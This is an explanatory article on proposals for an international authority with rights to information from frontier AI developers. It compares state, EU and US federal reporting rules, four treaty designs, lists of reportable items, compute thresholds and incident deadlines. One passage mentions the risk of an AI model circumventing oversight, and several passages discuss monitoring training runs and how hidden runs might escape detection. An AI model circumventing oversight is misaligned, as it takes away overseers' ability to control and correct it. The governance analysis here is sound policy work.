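# An international oversight authority with rights to information from frontier AI developers

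## The idea of an international authority, and who can see inside AI developers now

An international oversight authority for frontier AI would be a body that several states set up together, with a legal right to obtain information from the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Proposals differ in name, membership and ambition, but they start from the same problem. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build systems that affect people everywhere, yet governments outside a developer's own country usually have no right to learn how it tested a model or what the results were.

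In April 2026, the US company Anthropic gave a restricted release to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems on its own. Hospitals, banks and ministries around the world run those operating systems. The European Union's AI Act gives its regulator some powers over foreign developers that serve its market, but governments outside the EU could only read what Anthropic chose to publish and ask for more, with no power to require an answer. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that on 12 June the US government issued an export control directive that blocked access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, for anyone who was not a US citizen.

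### The terms

A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Its home state is the country whose law governs it and which can order it to disclose or withhold information. An information right is a legal entitlement to obtain specified information, by report, request, testing or inspection, which the holder of the information must honour. The obligation is the most important part of this definition, because much of what governments now know about unreleased models comes from companies that share it voluntarily and could stop. Pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders evaluate a model before its release, is still largely voluntary.

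"At or near the highest current level of capability" is too vague for a statute. Legislators have mostly used training compute as a stand-in, measured as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The California Legislature's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run. The law covers a company as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold, so some duties can apply before the model is finished. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. The US federal process described below uses a classified test of hacking ability instead of compute. A model trained with little compute but unusually good at hacking could therefore fall under the federal process and not California's law, while the reverse could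 be true of a huge model with modest cyber skills.

A serious incident is an event involving an AI system that is grave enough to trigger a duty to report, and its definitions also differ. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a reference guide for laboratory staff, compares California's list of such incidents with the one in the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. The Code counts the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model) as a serious cybersecurity breach, while California's SB 53 counts unauthorized access to weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and hurt nobody with them, the developer would have to report the theft to the EU but, at least on that ground, not to California.

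### Four powers

Proposals for an international authority often conflate four powers that are better considered separately. The power to know lets an authority obtain information about a developer's models, tests, security and incidents. The power to set standards lets it define what counts as adequate testing or security. The power to certify lets it declare that a particular developer or model meets a standard. The power to stop lets it forbid or suspend a training run or a release.

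Setting standards, issuing certificates and halting training runs all depend on access to information. A body that writes standards without seeing the models has to trust the companies' descriptions of them. A certificate is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. Nobody can order a halt to a training run without knowing that the run exists, and somebody then has to verify that it ended. But a body can have a good deal of information and no power to act on it. California comes close to this arrangement. Its Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, and the state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to a million dollars per violation from a large developer that fails to file them or breaks its own published safety framework. But SB 53 does not set up a licence for new models, and CSIS notes that none of the newer state bills it examined includes the "kill switch"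 from an earlier Californian bill, a duty to be able to shut a model down completely.

In practice, a government can easily move from getting information about models to restricting their release. In June 2026 the US government asked developers for voluntary early access to their models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and on 8 July the press reported that the administration had cleared the broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to a licensing regime that is voluntary in name only.

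That reading goes somewhat beyond the law. The June order expressly rules out any mandatory licence, the export controls rest on separate legal powers, and the Center itself allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, a government that tests a developer's model can also block its release, and the developer will weigh this when deciding how much to show and how early. An international authority with rights to information but no power to block releases might get fuller answers, provided that the states behind it could not use its files to block releases themselves.

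### Public transparency and confidential disclosure

California's SB 53 requires AI developers to publish some information and to report other information confidentially to a regulator. A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Anyone can read these documents, including foreign governments. But the developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. It must describe and justify any redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

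Large developers also give California's Office of Emergency Services information that their public disclosures leave out. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets, each one sends the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of its models, including models the public may not know about. The office also receives incident reports. California exempts the summaries and the incident reports from its public records law, and restricts the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

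Governments abroad can read what AI developers publish, but developers disclose more in confidential reports, which fewer people can see. A published summary also gives those governments no way to ask follow-up questions. Most proposals for an international authority aim to give countries other than the developer's home state some access to confidential reporting.

### Who receives what at the end of 2026

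Government testing institutes have the fullest access, under voluntary agreements with developers. The US institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Evaluators from across the US government may take part, and testing can take place in classified settings.

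This access is deep, but its legal basis is weak. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* pointed out in May that CAISI had no permanent standing in law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided no public transparency about the testing. In 2024, CAISI's predecessor planned to work closely with its British counterpart on the safety feedback it gave those two companies. The May 2026 announcement refers to information-sharing and to understanding within government, but doesn't mention any foreign recipient.

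The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), is the clearest case of confidential access across a border. This government body tests American models before release, although it has no legal authority over their developers. Its access lasts only as long as the developers and their home government permit. In 2026 the US government asked US companies to stop sharing new models with AISI before release but has since reversed that request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

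Companies also inform one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has an agreement under which member firms exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A warning can reach a company in another country this way, but no government gains a right to see it.

Legal duties come mainly from three US states, and at the end of 2026 only California's are in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the three as one regulatory template with local additions. New York requires more detailed safety frameworks and faster incident reports than California, and the reports go to state regulators. In Illinois, the summaries on internal use go to the state's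 emergency management agency, and incident reports go to both that agency and the state Attorney General, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The Illinois law is also the first in the US to make large frontier developers undergo annual compliance audits by independent third parties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

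None of this gives another country a right to information. Under SB 53, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the state Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and national security. The list includes no foreign or international body. The law's whistleblower provision protects safety staff who take their concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but it does not cover reports to foreign regulators. A foreign government that wanted a Californian incident report would in effect depend on the US federal government to pass it on.

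The US federal government has a process for getting access to frontier models, but developers don't have to take part. The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, uses this benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Confidentiality and nondisclosure terms protect what they hand over.

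The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders know about it only from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models, leaving out those whose weights anyone can download. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible, which would give the government little view of models still in development. It was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. This was still unclear on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed as unanswered whether the framework rules out sharing models with other governments at all. An ally that asks a US company for access to a model therefore cannot tell whether the company has promised not to give it.

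The newest arrangement is the White House accord of 29 September, in which six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, volunteered for internal controls and outside audits. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a board-level compliance review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor the company hires may well learn a lot, but the accord is voluntary and gives no government, American or foreign, a right to information.

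### One central body or a network of national ones

The case for a central authority starts from this patchwork. A developer active in California, New York, Illinois and the EU will soon have to describe the same incident to several offices, under different definitions and on different deadlines. A single set of reports would avoid this repetition and give every reader the same facts. The overlap between existing frameworks makes this plausible. CSIS compared nine of them, from state bills to the EU Code and the voluntary commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and found the same four duties in all of them: keep a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and mitigate them. The frameworks differ on which companies, models and harms they cover. The EU, for instance, includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, while the US bills are limited to mass casualties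 and damage above a billion dollars. A common report would therefore need a body with the authority to set the definitions, and no national body can do that for the others.

A central body could also compare developers. An institute that sees only three companies' models cannot tell whether a fourth company is more careless, and two institutes cannot directly compare their results if they ran different tests with different degrees of access. Comparison is even harder when one government's benchmark is classified, because others cannot repeat it.

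For most countries, though, the strongest attraction of an international authority is assurance that they could not produce themselves. The EU Code indicates what a serious evaluation requires: access to the model's internal activations and its reasoning traces where appropriate, a version with minimal guardrails if one exists, a recommended minimum of twenty working days before release, and enough computing power and engineers to use that time. Few governments could assemble such a team. Even if a hundred could, no developer would agree to a hundred separate examinations of each model. A shared body could examine each model once and report to all its members.

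Supporters of a network would leave testing with national institutes and have them pool their methods and findings. A modest version already exists. Institutes from several countries, including Britain and the United States, have met as an international network since November 2024 and run joint testing exercises, though China was not a founding member. The main argument for building on this network is that access depends on trust and legal authority. CAISI can examine a model with its safeguards removed, in a classified room, because it is part of the government of the developers' home country. An international staff would start without that standing and would probably need a treaty to get it.

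Concentrating information in one authority also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in US federal systems could attract malicious actors, and a single archive on every frontier developer in the world would be an even more attractive target. Separate jurisdictions can also try different rules before one is fixed for all of them. Legislators in California and New York removed third-party evaluation from their bills before the final text, whereas Illinois kept a requirement for independent audits. A central authority founded in 2025 might well have adopted the weaker rule for everyone.

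The network's weakness is that each member shares only what its government allows. Britain has one of the best-established testing institutes, yet its early access still depended on a decision in Washington. A country with no institute has nothing to offer in exchange and is likely to receive only summaries, if anything. On present evidence, a network is the quicker way to get more testing done, but it does little for governments that had no right to information in the first place.

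How much the choice of structure matters depends on whether a developer's home state can block the transfer of information abroad. If national institutes had a binding duty to share specified findings, outside governments would get most of what they want from a central authority. A central authority would add little if it could see only what each home state released.

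## Treaty bodies designed by researchers

Researchers have drafted several international authorities since 2023, and some drafts include the wording of treaty articles. The drafts differ most in how much information a home state could withhold. The mildest proposes an organization that might only collect its members' own reports. The most ambitious would require American and Chinese inspectors to approve a training run in writing before it started.

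Maas and Villalobos surveyed proposed AI institutions in 2023, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made from 2023 onward. The most common proposal is a treaty body that supervises every training run above a set amount of compute. The suggested thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, mostly well below those in current law. Several proposals add a joint international laboratory, which would be the only one allowed to build the largest models.

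Framework conventions are less common. In these, states agree on broad duties and fill in the details through later protocols, as in the UN climate convention. Villalobos and Maas favour this form because a separate treaty for each AI issue could fragment the law. Judging by the review, the most neglected kind is a body that would mainly collect reports of AI incidents and warn other countries. Scholefield and colleagues want incident reporting as groundwork that might build public support for a treaty, but they leave it out of the provisions of their proposed treaty.

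### An organization that might monitor

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed an early version of the idea in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. Some of them worked at universities and others at two frontier developers, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They described a scientific commission, a partnership to widen access to AI, a joint safety research project and an Advanced AI Governance Organization. Only the Governance Organization would oversee developers. It would write international safety standards, help governments adopt them and possibly monitor compliance, which no international body was doing for AI at the time.

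The design leaves monitoring open, so it does not settle who owes information. In the mildest version, states would report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, and developers might register their training runs. A more intrusive organization would examine whether each country had adopted good rules, and sometimes whether it enforced them, as the Financial Action Task Force does with its standards against money laundering. The most intrusive version would find and inspect large data centres. Only in this version could the organization see much that a home state had not chosen to pass on.

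The design sets no compute threshold and gives the organization no power to stop a training run. Its leverage would come from its members, who could refuse AI products from countries it had not certified or make access to computing resources conditional on taking part.

Ho and colleagues raised the main objections themselves. AI develops faster than international standards are usually set, so they suggested working with faster expert bodies and, for urgent risks, starting with a small group of frontier states, though they admitted that such a group would find it harder to enlist other countries later. States might also stay out because they expect rivals to cheat or fear that inspectors will expose state secrets. They replied that large training runs need too much computing power to hide easily, and that automated monitoring might allow close inspection without revealing secrets. Such monitoring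 was still largely undeveloped in 2023, and they noted that talks on verification often fail, as they did for the Biological Weapons Convention.

They offered less guidance on scope. Billions of people already use AI, and a frontier model is outdated and widely available a year later, so somebody would have to keep redefining which systems are controlled. They also observed that states are harder to persuade when monitoring is more intrusive. Each later design strikes some balance between intrusiveness and the likelihood that states will agree.

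### Inspections, with chips as the reward

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed inspections, but only as a distant goal. He modelled his International AI Agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. The AI agency would likewise spread access to frontier AI and oversee its development.

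Developers would owe information first to their own governments. Before a training run above the threshold, which Belfield put at about 10^26 operations, a developer would notify its regulator. In time it might have to submit a risk assessment or wait for approval. It would also report on its security and share the results of safety tests. The agency would harmonise these national rules and check that members applied them. It could begin by comparing companies' publications with their own policies, national law and the findings of testing institutes. Next it would monitor data centres remotely, using cryptographic methods that reveal nothing about the content of a computation. Inspectors would eventually visit the largest data centres, perhaps only to examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring. Belfield pointed out that the IAEA took thirteen years after its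 founding to agree on a model for inspections. For a long time, then, his agency would get most of its information from national institutes.

A second treaty would give states a reason to join. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members may not export nuclear material to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would apply the same rule to advanced AI chips. Countries that make the chips, or the machines and parts needed to make them, would sell large quantities only to countries that the agency had found compliant. A registry would track each chip from factory to destruction, and could start with reports from as few as six companies. New chips outperform old ones within a few years, so a country could not avoid the controls by stockpiling. Some evidence supports this approach. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and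 others that found treaties more effective when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms.

This incentive works on countries that buy chips. Belfield listed five suppliers whose participation the agreement needs: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The United States is also home to most frontier developers. If Washington stopped passing reports to the agency, the other four could in theory cut off their part of the supply chain. But they joined the existing export controls partly because of their alliance with the United States.

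Belfield answered several objections to the nuclear comparison. One is that states agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI now. He replied that the main states already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing would supply the missing evidence. But foreign institutes can test American models early only while the US government allows it, as Britain's experience in 2026 suggests, so other governments may not get the evidence. Another objection is that nobody can count software the way they count uranium. Belfield accepted this for finished models but not for training, because on 2024 trends a training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of advanced chips and as much power as a city of a million people. He also rejected the charge that the IAEA has failed.

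He acknowledged that the chip agreement has drawbacks. It would encourage smuggling, home-grown chip industries and training methods that need less compute, though he noted that existing export controls already do. It would divide countries into those that may have the chips and those that may not, which large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent. It could also antagonise China. He replied that current controls cut China off, while the agreement would let it regain access in exchange for verified assurances. However, he also thought the agency would probably consist of US allies without China, because of rivalry, espionage fears and Chinese objections to the chip controls. It isn't clear how China could earn a certificate from a body it was unlikely to join.

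### Three audits and a conditional pause

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would need both the United States and China as members. It would cover private and public developers, and ideally military models as well as civilian ones. The duty to provide information would begin at a compute threshold, for which Scholefield and colleagues give no number. A network of national safety institutes would set and revise the threshold and decide how to count compute.

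Above the threshold, a developer would face three audits. In the model audit, an institute or another public body would test the model and try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Its staff would have some access to the model's internal workings and repeat the tests during development, at intervals the institutes approve. The security audit would check protection against theft and intrusion. The governance audit would look at how the company manages risk and whether its staff take safety seriously. Accredited private firms could carry out the security and governance audits, which usually expose less sensitive material. Cloud companies would also have to verify their customers' identities and report how much compute each customer uses.

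If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, member states must ensure that its development pauses. The paper's abstract gives the network itself the authority to pause development, but the detailed provisions make states responsible for enforcement. An institute's finding would therefore legally oblige the home state to ensure the pause, but the state could still fail to do so.

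The treaty might also give foreign governments less information than it seems to. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Ziosi and others, who expect that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own jurisdictions. Other institutes would then have to recognise the results. A French or Japanese official would learn that the American institute had found a model acceptable, but might not learn why.

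The main objection, which Scholefield and colleagues concede, is that nobody yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive. Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also report Righetti's argument that a low score on a test of dangerous skills is reassuring but a high score proves little, because a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Righetti recommends harder tests that would persuade policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers prove that their models are safe, though they accept that full proof is impossible today.

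Scholefield and colleagues propose combining evidence from all three audits, and perhaps requiring a safety case, a structured argument that risks stay below a set level. They write that institutes "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, but the duty to pause applies only once institutes determine that it is not. With tests this immature, an institute could often be unable to determine whether the risk is acceptable, and the treaty needs a rule for that case.

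Others doubt that any such treaty is feasible soon. Klein and Patrick expect short-term progress to come from non-binding agreements and shared norms, because the major powers compete and negotiations are slow. Scholefield and colleagues accept that opinion may have to shift first, perhaps after a serious incident, but they still prefer a treaty because the risks are severe and cross borders easily. They would start with security and governance audits, which other high-risk industries already undergo.

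### An agreement to prevent superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction if anyone builds it before working out how to control it. Their agreement would ban training more capable general models, possibly for decades. The authority would collect information to check that nobody was breaking the ban.

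The duty to report starts with chips. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility open to monitoring. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the same deadline, the state would give the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical arm, a register of these clusters listing the location, type, number and connections of their chips, and serial numbers where available. The state would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until the body had certified its destruction.

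The agreement also sets three compute thresholds:

- Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations would be illegal.
- For models that existed before the agreement, any further training above 10^23 operations would be illegal.
- Permitted runs above 10^22 operations would need a report in advance, approval and monitoring.

The ceiling for new models, 10^24 operations, is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, which trigger duties rather than bans. Between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 today, and the ban would have lost most of its effect. They therefore also want to restrict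 research into more efficient training and better chips.

For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the state would submit all the training code and data, and an estimate of the compute. Staff of the technical body could examine this material under supervision but could not take copies away. United States and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could request copies of the model during training and order a pause if the copies showed worrying abilities.

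In practice, two governments would hold most of these rights. The technical body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China, while other members would depend on what those two chose to share. An Executive Council, initially made up of the same two countries, would govern the agreement. Either could veto the technical body's decisions, so China, for example, could prevent an American training run from starting, and the United States could apparently overrule an order to pause one already under way. Challenge inspections at suspected secret sites would need both countries' consent, so each could block an inspection on its own territory.

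Scher and colleagues respond to a long list of objections. They reply to readers who would rather pause later that nobody can predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and that controlling a dangerous model is harder once it exists. They defend a research ban against the complaint that it is extreme by arguing that a limit on compute fails if algorithms keep improving. Others fear that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that risk but think it smaller than the danger of a few people controlling a superintelligence. This reply depends on their forecast, so someone who thinks superintelligence unlikely would have little reason to accept the surveillance.

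The researchers also acknowledge that, because the chips would still exist, a country that broke the agreement might move quickly, before others could stop it. They considered having the chips destroyed but decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI. They say the design also assumes that training advanced AI still takes a lot of computing power, and that models already in use cannot do much to create superintelligence. They made the second judgement in August 2025 and warned that monitoring would get harder as models improved.

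When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026, they repeated that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist. They see the agreement as an end goal that states could approach in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

### One training run under four designs

Suppose an American company plans a run of 5 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100 chips in its own data centre. At half the chips' rated speed, which is realistic but optimistic, the run would last about 117 days. It would pass 10^22 operations in under four minutes, 10^24 in under six hours and 10^26 on the 24th day.

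Ho and colleagues' Governance Organization might learn very little about this run. If it only reviewed national rules, it would know what American law required of the company but not that the run existed. A system for registering training runs would give it only a record of the run, and inspections might show only that a data centre was in heavy use.

Belfield's agency would do somewhat better. The company would notify the US government before starting, and the American testing institute might tell its foreign counterparts the start date, since Belfield expected institutes to share that sort of information. The chip registry would show where the 100,000 chips were, and once remote monitoring existed, the agency could also check that nobody was using them for an undeclared run. But the agency would not routinely see the model, and if China did not join, it might never learn of a Chinese run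 of the same size.

Under the conditional treaty, assuming the institutes set the threshold no higher than 10^26, testers would examine the model during training. They might find a dangerous ability in the second month rather than after release. Compute reports from cloud companies would not help, because this company owns its chips. If the company hid the run, the institutes would have to rely on signs such as chip purchases and electricity use.

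The superintelligence agreement would put the data centre on the technical body's register long before the company planned a training run. The run would use 500 times the computation allowed, so the body would refuse it without a special exemption. If the company started anyway, on-site monitors would have less than six hours to notice before the run passed the limit. A run cut down to 10^23 operations could be legal, but the company would first have to give the technical body access to its code and data and wait for both an American and a Chinese signature.

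| Design | Who owes information | What triggers the duty | Who checks | What the body could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI Governance Organization (2023) | States; developers under the stricter options | Not specified | The organization, through reports, reviews of national rules or inspections | Set standards and certify countries, whose trade partners could act on the result |
| International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement (2024) | Developers, to their home states; chip companies, to a registry | Training above about 10^26 operations; transfers of advanced chips | National regulators and institutes, later also the agency | Find a country non-compliant, which would cut off its chip imports |
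| Conditional AI safety treaty (2025) | Developers and cloud companies | A compute threshold that the institutes would set | Public institutes for models; accredited firms for security and governance | Find a risk unacceptable, which would oblige states to pause development |
| Superintelligence agreement (2025) | States, for themselves and their companies | Clusters above 16 H100s; training above 10^22 operations | The technical body, US and Chinese inspectors, intelligence services | Refuse or pause a run, call for sanctions, and recommend sabotage or military action as a last resort |

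## What developers would have to report, and when

Except for the superintelligence agreement, these designs mostly don't specify what a developer's report would contain. Two papers on voluntary disclosure supply much of the detail. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts the information into three groups (development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations) and proposes recipients for each. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025), by the designer of the Secure Chips Agreement, lists eight items to share before training, from the dates of the run to the people who will test the model.

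An authority could keep what developers report in a model registry, a list with one entry per model. The developer would open the entry before training and update it at each later stage. Ho and colleagues suggested registering training runs, but a register of runs alone would not cover several of the items below, which exist only after training ends.

### From the training plan to the release

| Stage | Information | What it reveals | Why it is sensitive | Who has proposed or required it |
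|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Dates of the run and expected compute | When to prepare tests; whether a legal threshold applies | Rivals could infer costs and release dates | Belfield |
| Before training | Description of the training data | Risky specialisms, such as biological sequences; steps against data poisoning | Trade secrets; possible evidence in copyright suits | Belfield; Kolt and colleagues |
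| Before training | Expected capability and risk level | Whether the developer expects to cross a danger threshold | Rivals learn about performance | Belfield |
| Before training | Location, owner and power supply of the data centre | Where training happens and who answers for it | Could help saboteurs and spies | Belfield |
| Before training | Security measures | How hard the model would be to steal | Details expose weak points | Belfield; SB 53, in published form |
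| Before training | Names, resources and time of the evaluators | Whether the tests are likely to be thorough | Low | Belfield |
| During training | Architecture, training objectives and methods | How the model acquires its abilities | Rivals could copy them | Kolt and colleagues, for governments only |
| During training | Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Surprises that the plan did not predict | Shows attackers what the model can do | Kolt and colleagues; Scholefield and colleagues |
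| Internal use | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Risks from models the public cannot use | Exposes unreleased products | California and New York law |
| Release | Safety tests, safeguards and monitoring | Whether protection matches the risk | Details help people evade the safeguards | Kolt and colleagues; state laws and the EU Code, in part |
| After release | Incidents and near misses | Which safeguards fail in practice | Liability and reputation | Kolt and colleagues; state laws and the EU Code, for some incidents |

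Belfield argues for early notice because governments used to learn about powerful new models from company blog posts. With some months' warning, a testing institute could reserve staff and a cyber agency could help protect the data centre. He expected companies to object to the paperwork, but argued that they already have all the information on the list, since nobody begins such an expensive training run without knowing when and where it will happen.

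He found it harder to decide who should see the answers. He proposed that a company tell the public only that its security is sufficient, but tell its home government which of the five security levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation, it has reached and how. For dates, compute, data and expected capability, he set out the advantages and disadvantages of publication and left the choice open.

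Kolt and colleagues proposed that details of architecture, training methods and upcoming runs go only to governments. Test results, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own. Kolt and colleagues conceded that the boundary between the two categories is blurred. The best techniques for aligning a model with its developer's intentions are safeguards, but they are also part of what makes the model capable, so it isn't obvious whether a rival should see them.

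Both papers describe confidential reporting to national governments. Kolt and colleagues wanted the recipient to protect secrets, understand the reports, have the legal authority to respond and be independent. An international authority might be more independent than a national agency, but it would have to develop the other three qualities from nothing.

Developers have to report least about how they use models inside the company. New York's RAISE Act will require the same quarterly summaries as California's SB 53, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. These summaries cover only the catastrophic risk assessments a company has made, so if it never assessed what an experimental model might do with internet access during training, it has nothing to summarise about that risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to comply with Californian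 and EU rules, covers models released to outsiders. It extends to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. An authority would learn more by asking for plain facts, such as which unreleased models are running, whether they can reach the internet and which safeguards are off.

California and New York require identical transparency reports when a developer releases a new model, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Kolt and colleagues would also have each company report the occasions when its internal procedures failed or it did not follow them.

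### What triggers the duty

Training compute has a practical advantage as a trigger, because a developer can estimate it before the run starts. The usual formula is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The 6 comes from counting arithmetic. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and in about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct the error. Only active parameters count, because many large models use just a fraction of their parameters on any one token.

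Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data:

C = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about an eighth of California's. The EU's threshold is a presumption, so a developer above it owes the safety duties unless the European AI Office grants a waiver, as Kodama and Chen explain.

The formula also helps a reader spot an inconsistent declaration. Belfield suggested comparing a run's duration, compute, dataset and expected capability, which should be roughly in proportion. Suppose the developer of this model says it has reserved 100,000 H100 chips for three months. At half their rated speed, those chips would finish the declared run in less than three days, and in three months they could do about thirty times as much computation. There may be an innocent explanation, such as several smaller experiments.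 The authority would at least know what to ask, though it would need inspections to confirm the answer.

A compute trigger that counts only the original training run can miss a model that is trained further. If the same developer stopped after 8 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24 operations, slightly under the EU's threshold. Another trillion tokens of later training would bring it to 1.08 × 10^25, over the threshold. Adding later training to the total, as California does, closes this gap. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, and then learns from the ones that score well. A rule has to specify whether the compute used to generate those answers counts toward the total.

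Compute is also a crude guide to danger. President Biden's executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its general threshold at 10^26 operations but used 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences, as Kolt and colleagues note. The lower figure reflected a judgement that a small biological model might be as worrying as a huge general one. Compute also doesn't indicate how a company uses a finished model. The company can use the same weights to answer customers' questions behind several filters, or run them overnight internally with the filters off.

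Measured capability is closer to what an authority wants to know, but somebody has to test the model to find out whether the developer must report. OpenAI's framework sorts models into three tiers of hacking ability. Models in the top tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI treats the result of one round of tests as a minimum, since better methods may draw more out of the model. It has also sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that it was. But the final decision rests on what the framework calls a "holistic judgment", so a less cautious company could place its model a tier lower on the same results and report nothing.

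Company size is the easiest trigger to apply but the weakest for this purpose. California's revenue threshold spares small firms the expense of its stricter duties, but a laboratory funded by investors may have hardly any revenue when it trains a frontier model, and a state laboratory may have none. An international authority should probably require a registry entry when compute passes a threshold, then use test results to determine how much more the developer must report.

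### Deadlines for reporting incidents

California, New York and the EU set different deadlines for reporting incidents, and they count the time from different events. Kodama and Chen set out the Californian and European deadlines, and the RAISE briefing gives New York's.

| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
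| RAISE | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the incident |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer becomes aware |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The developer becomes aware |
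| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days | The developer becomes aware |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The developer becomes aware |

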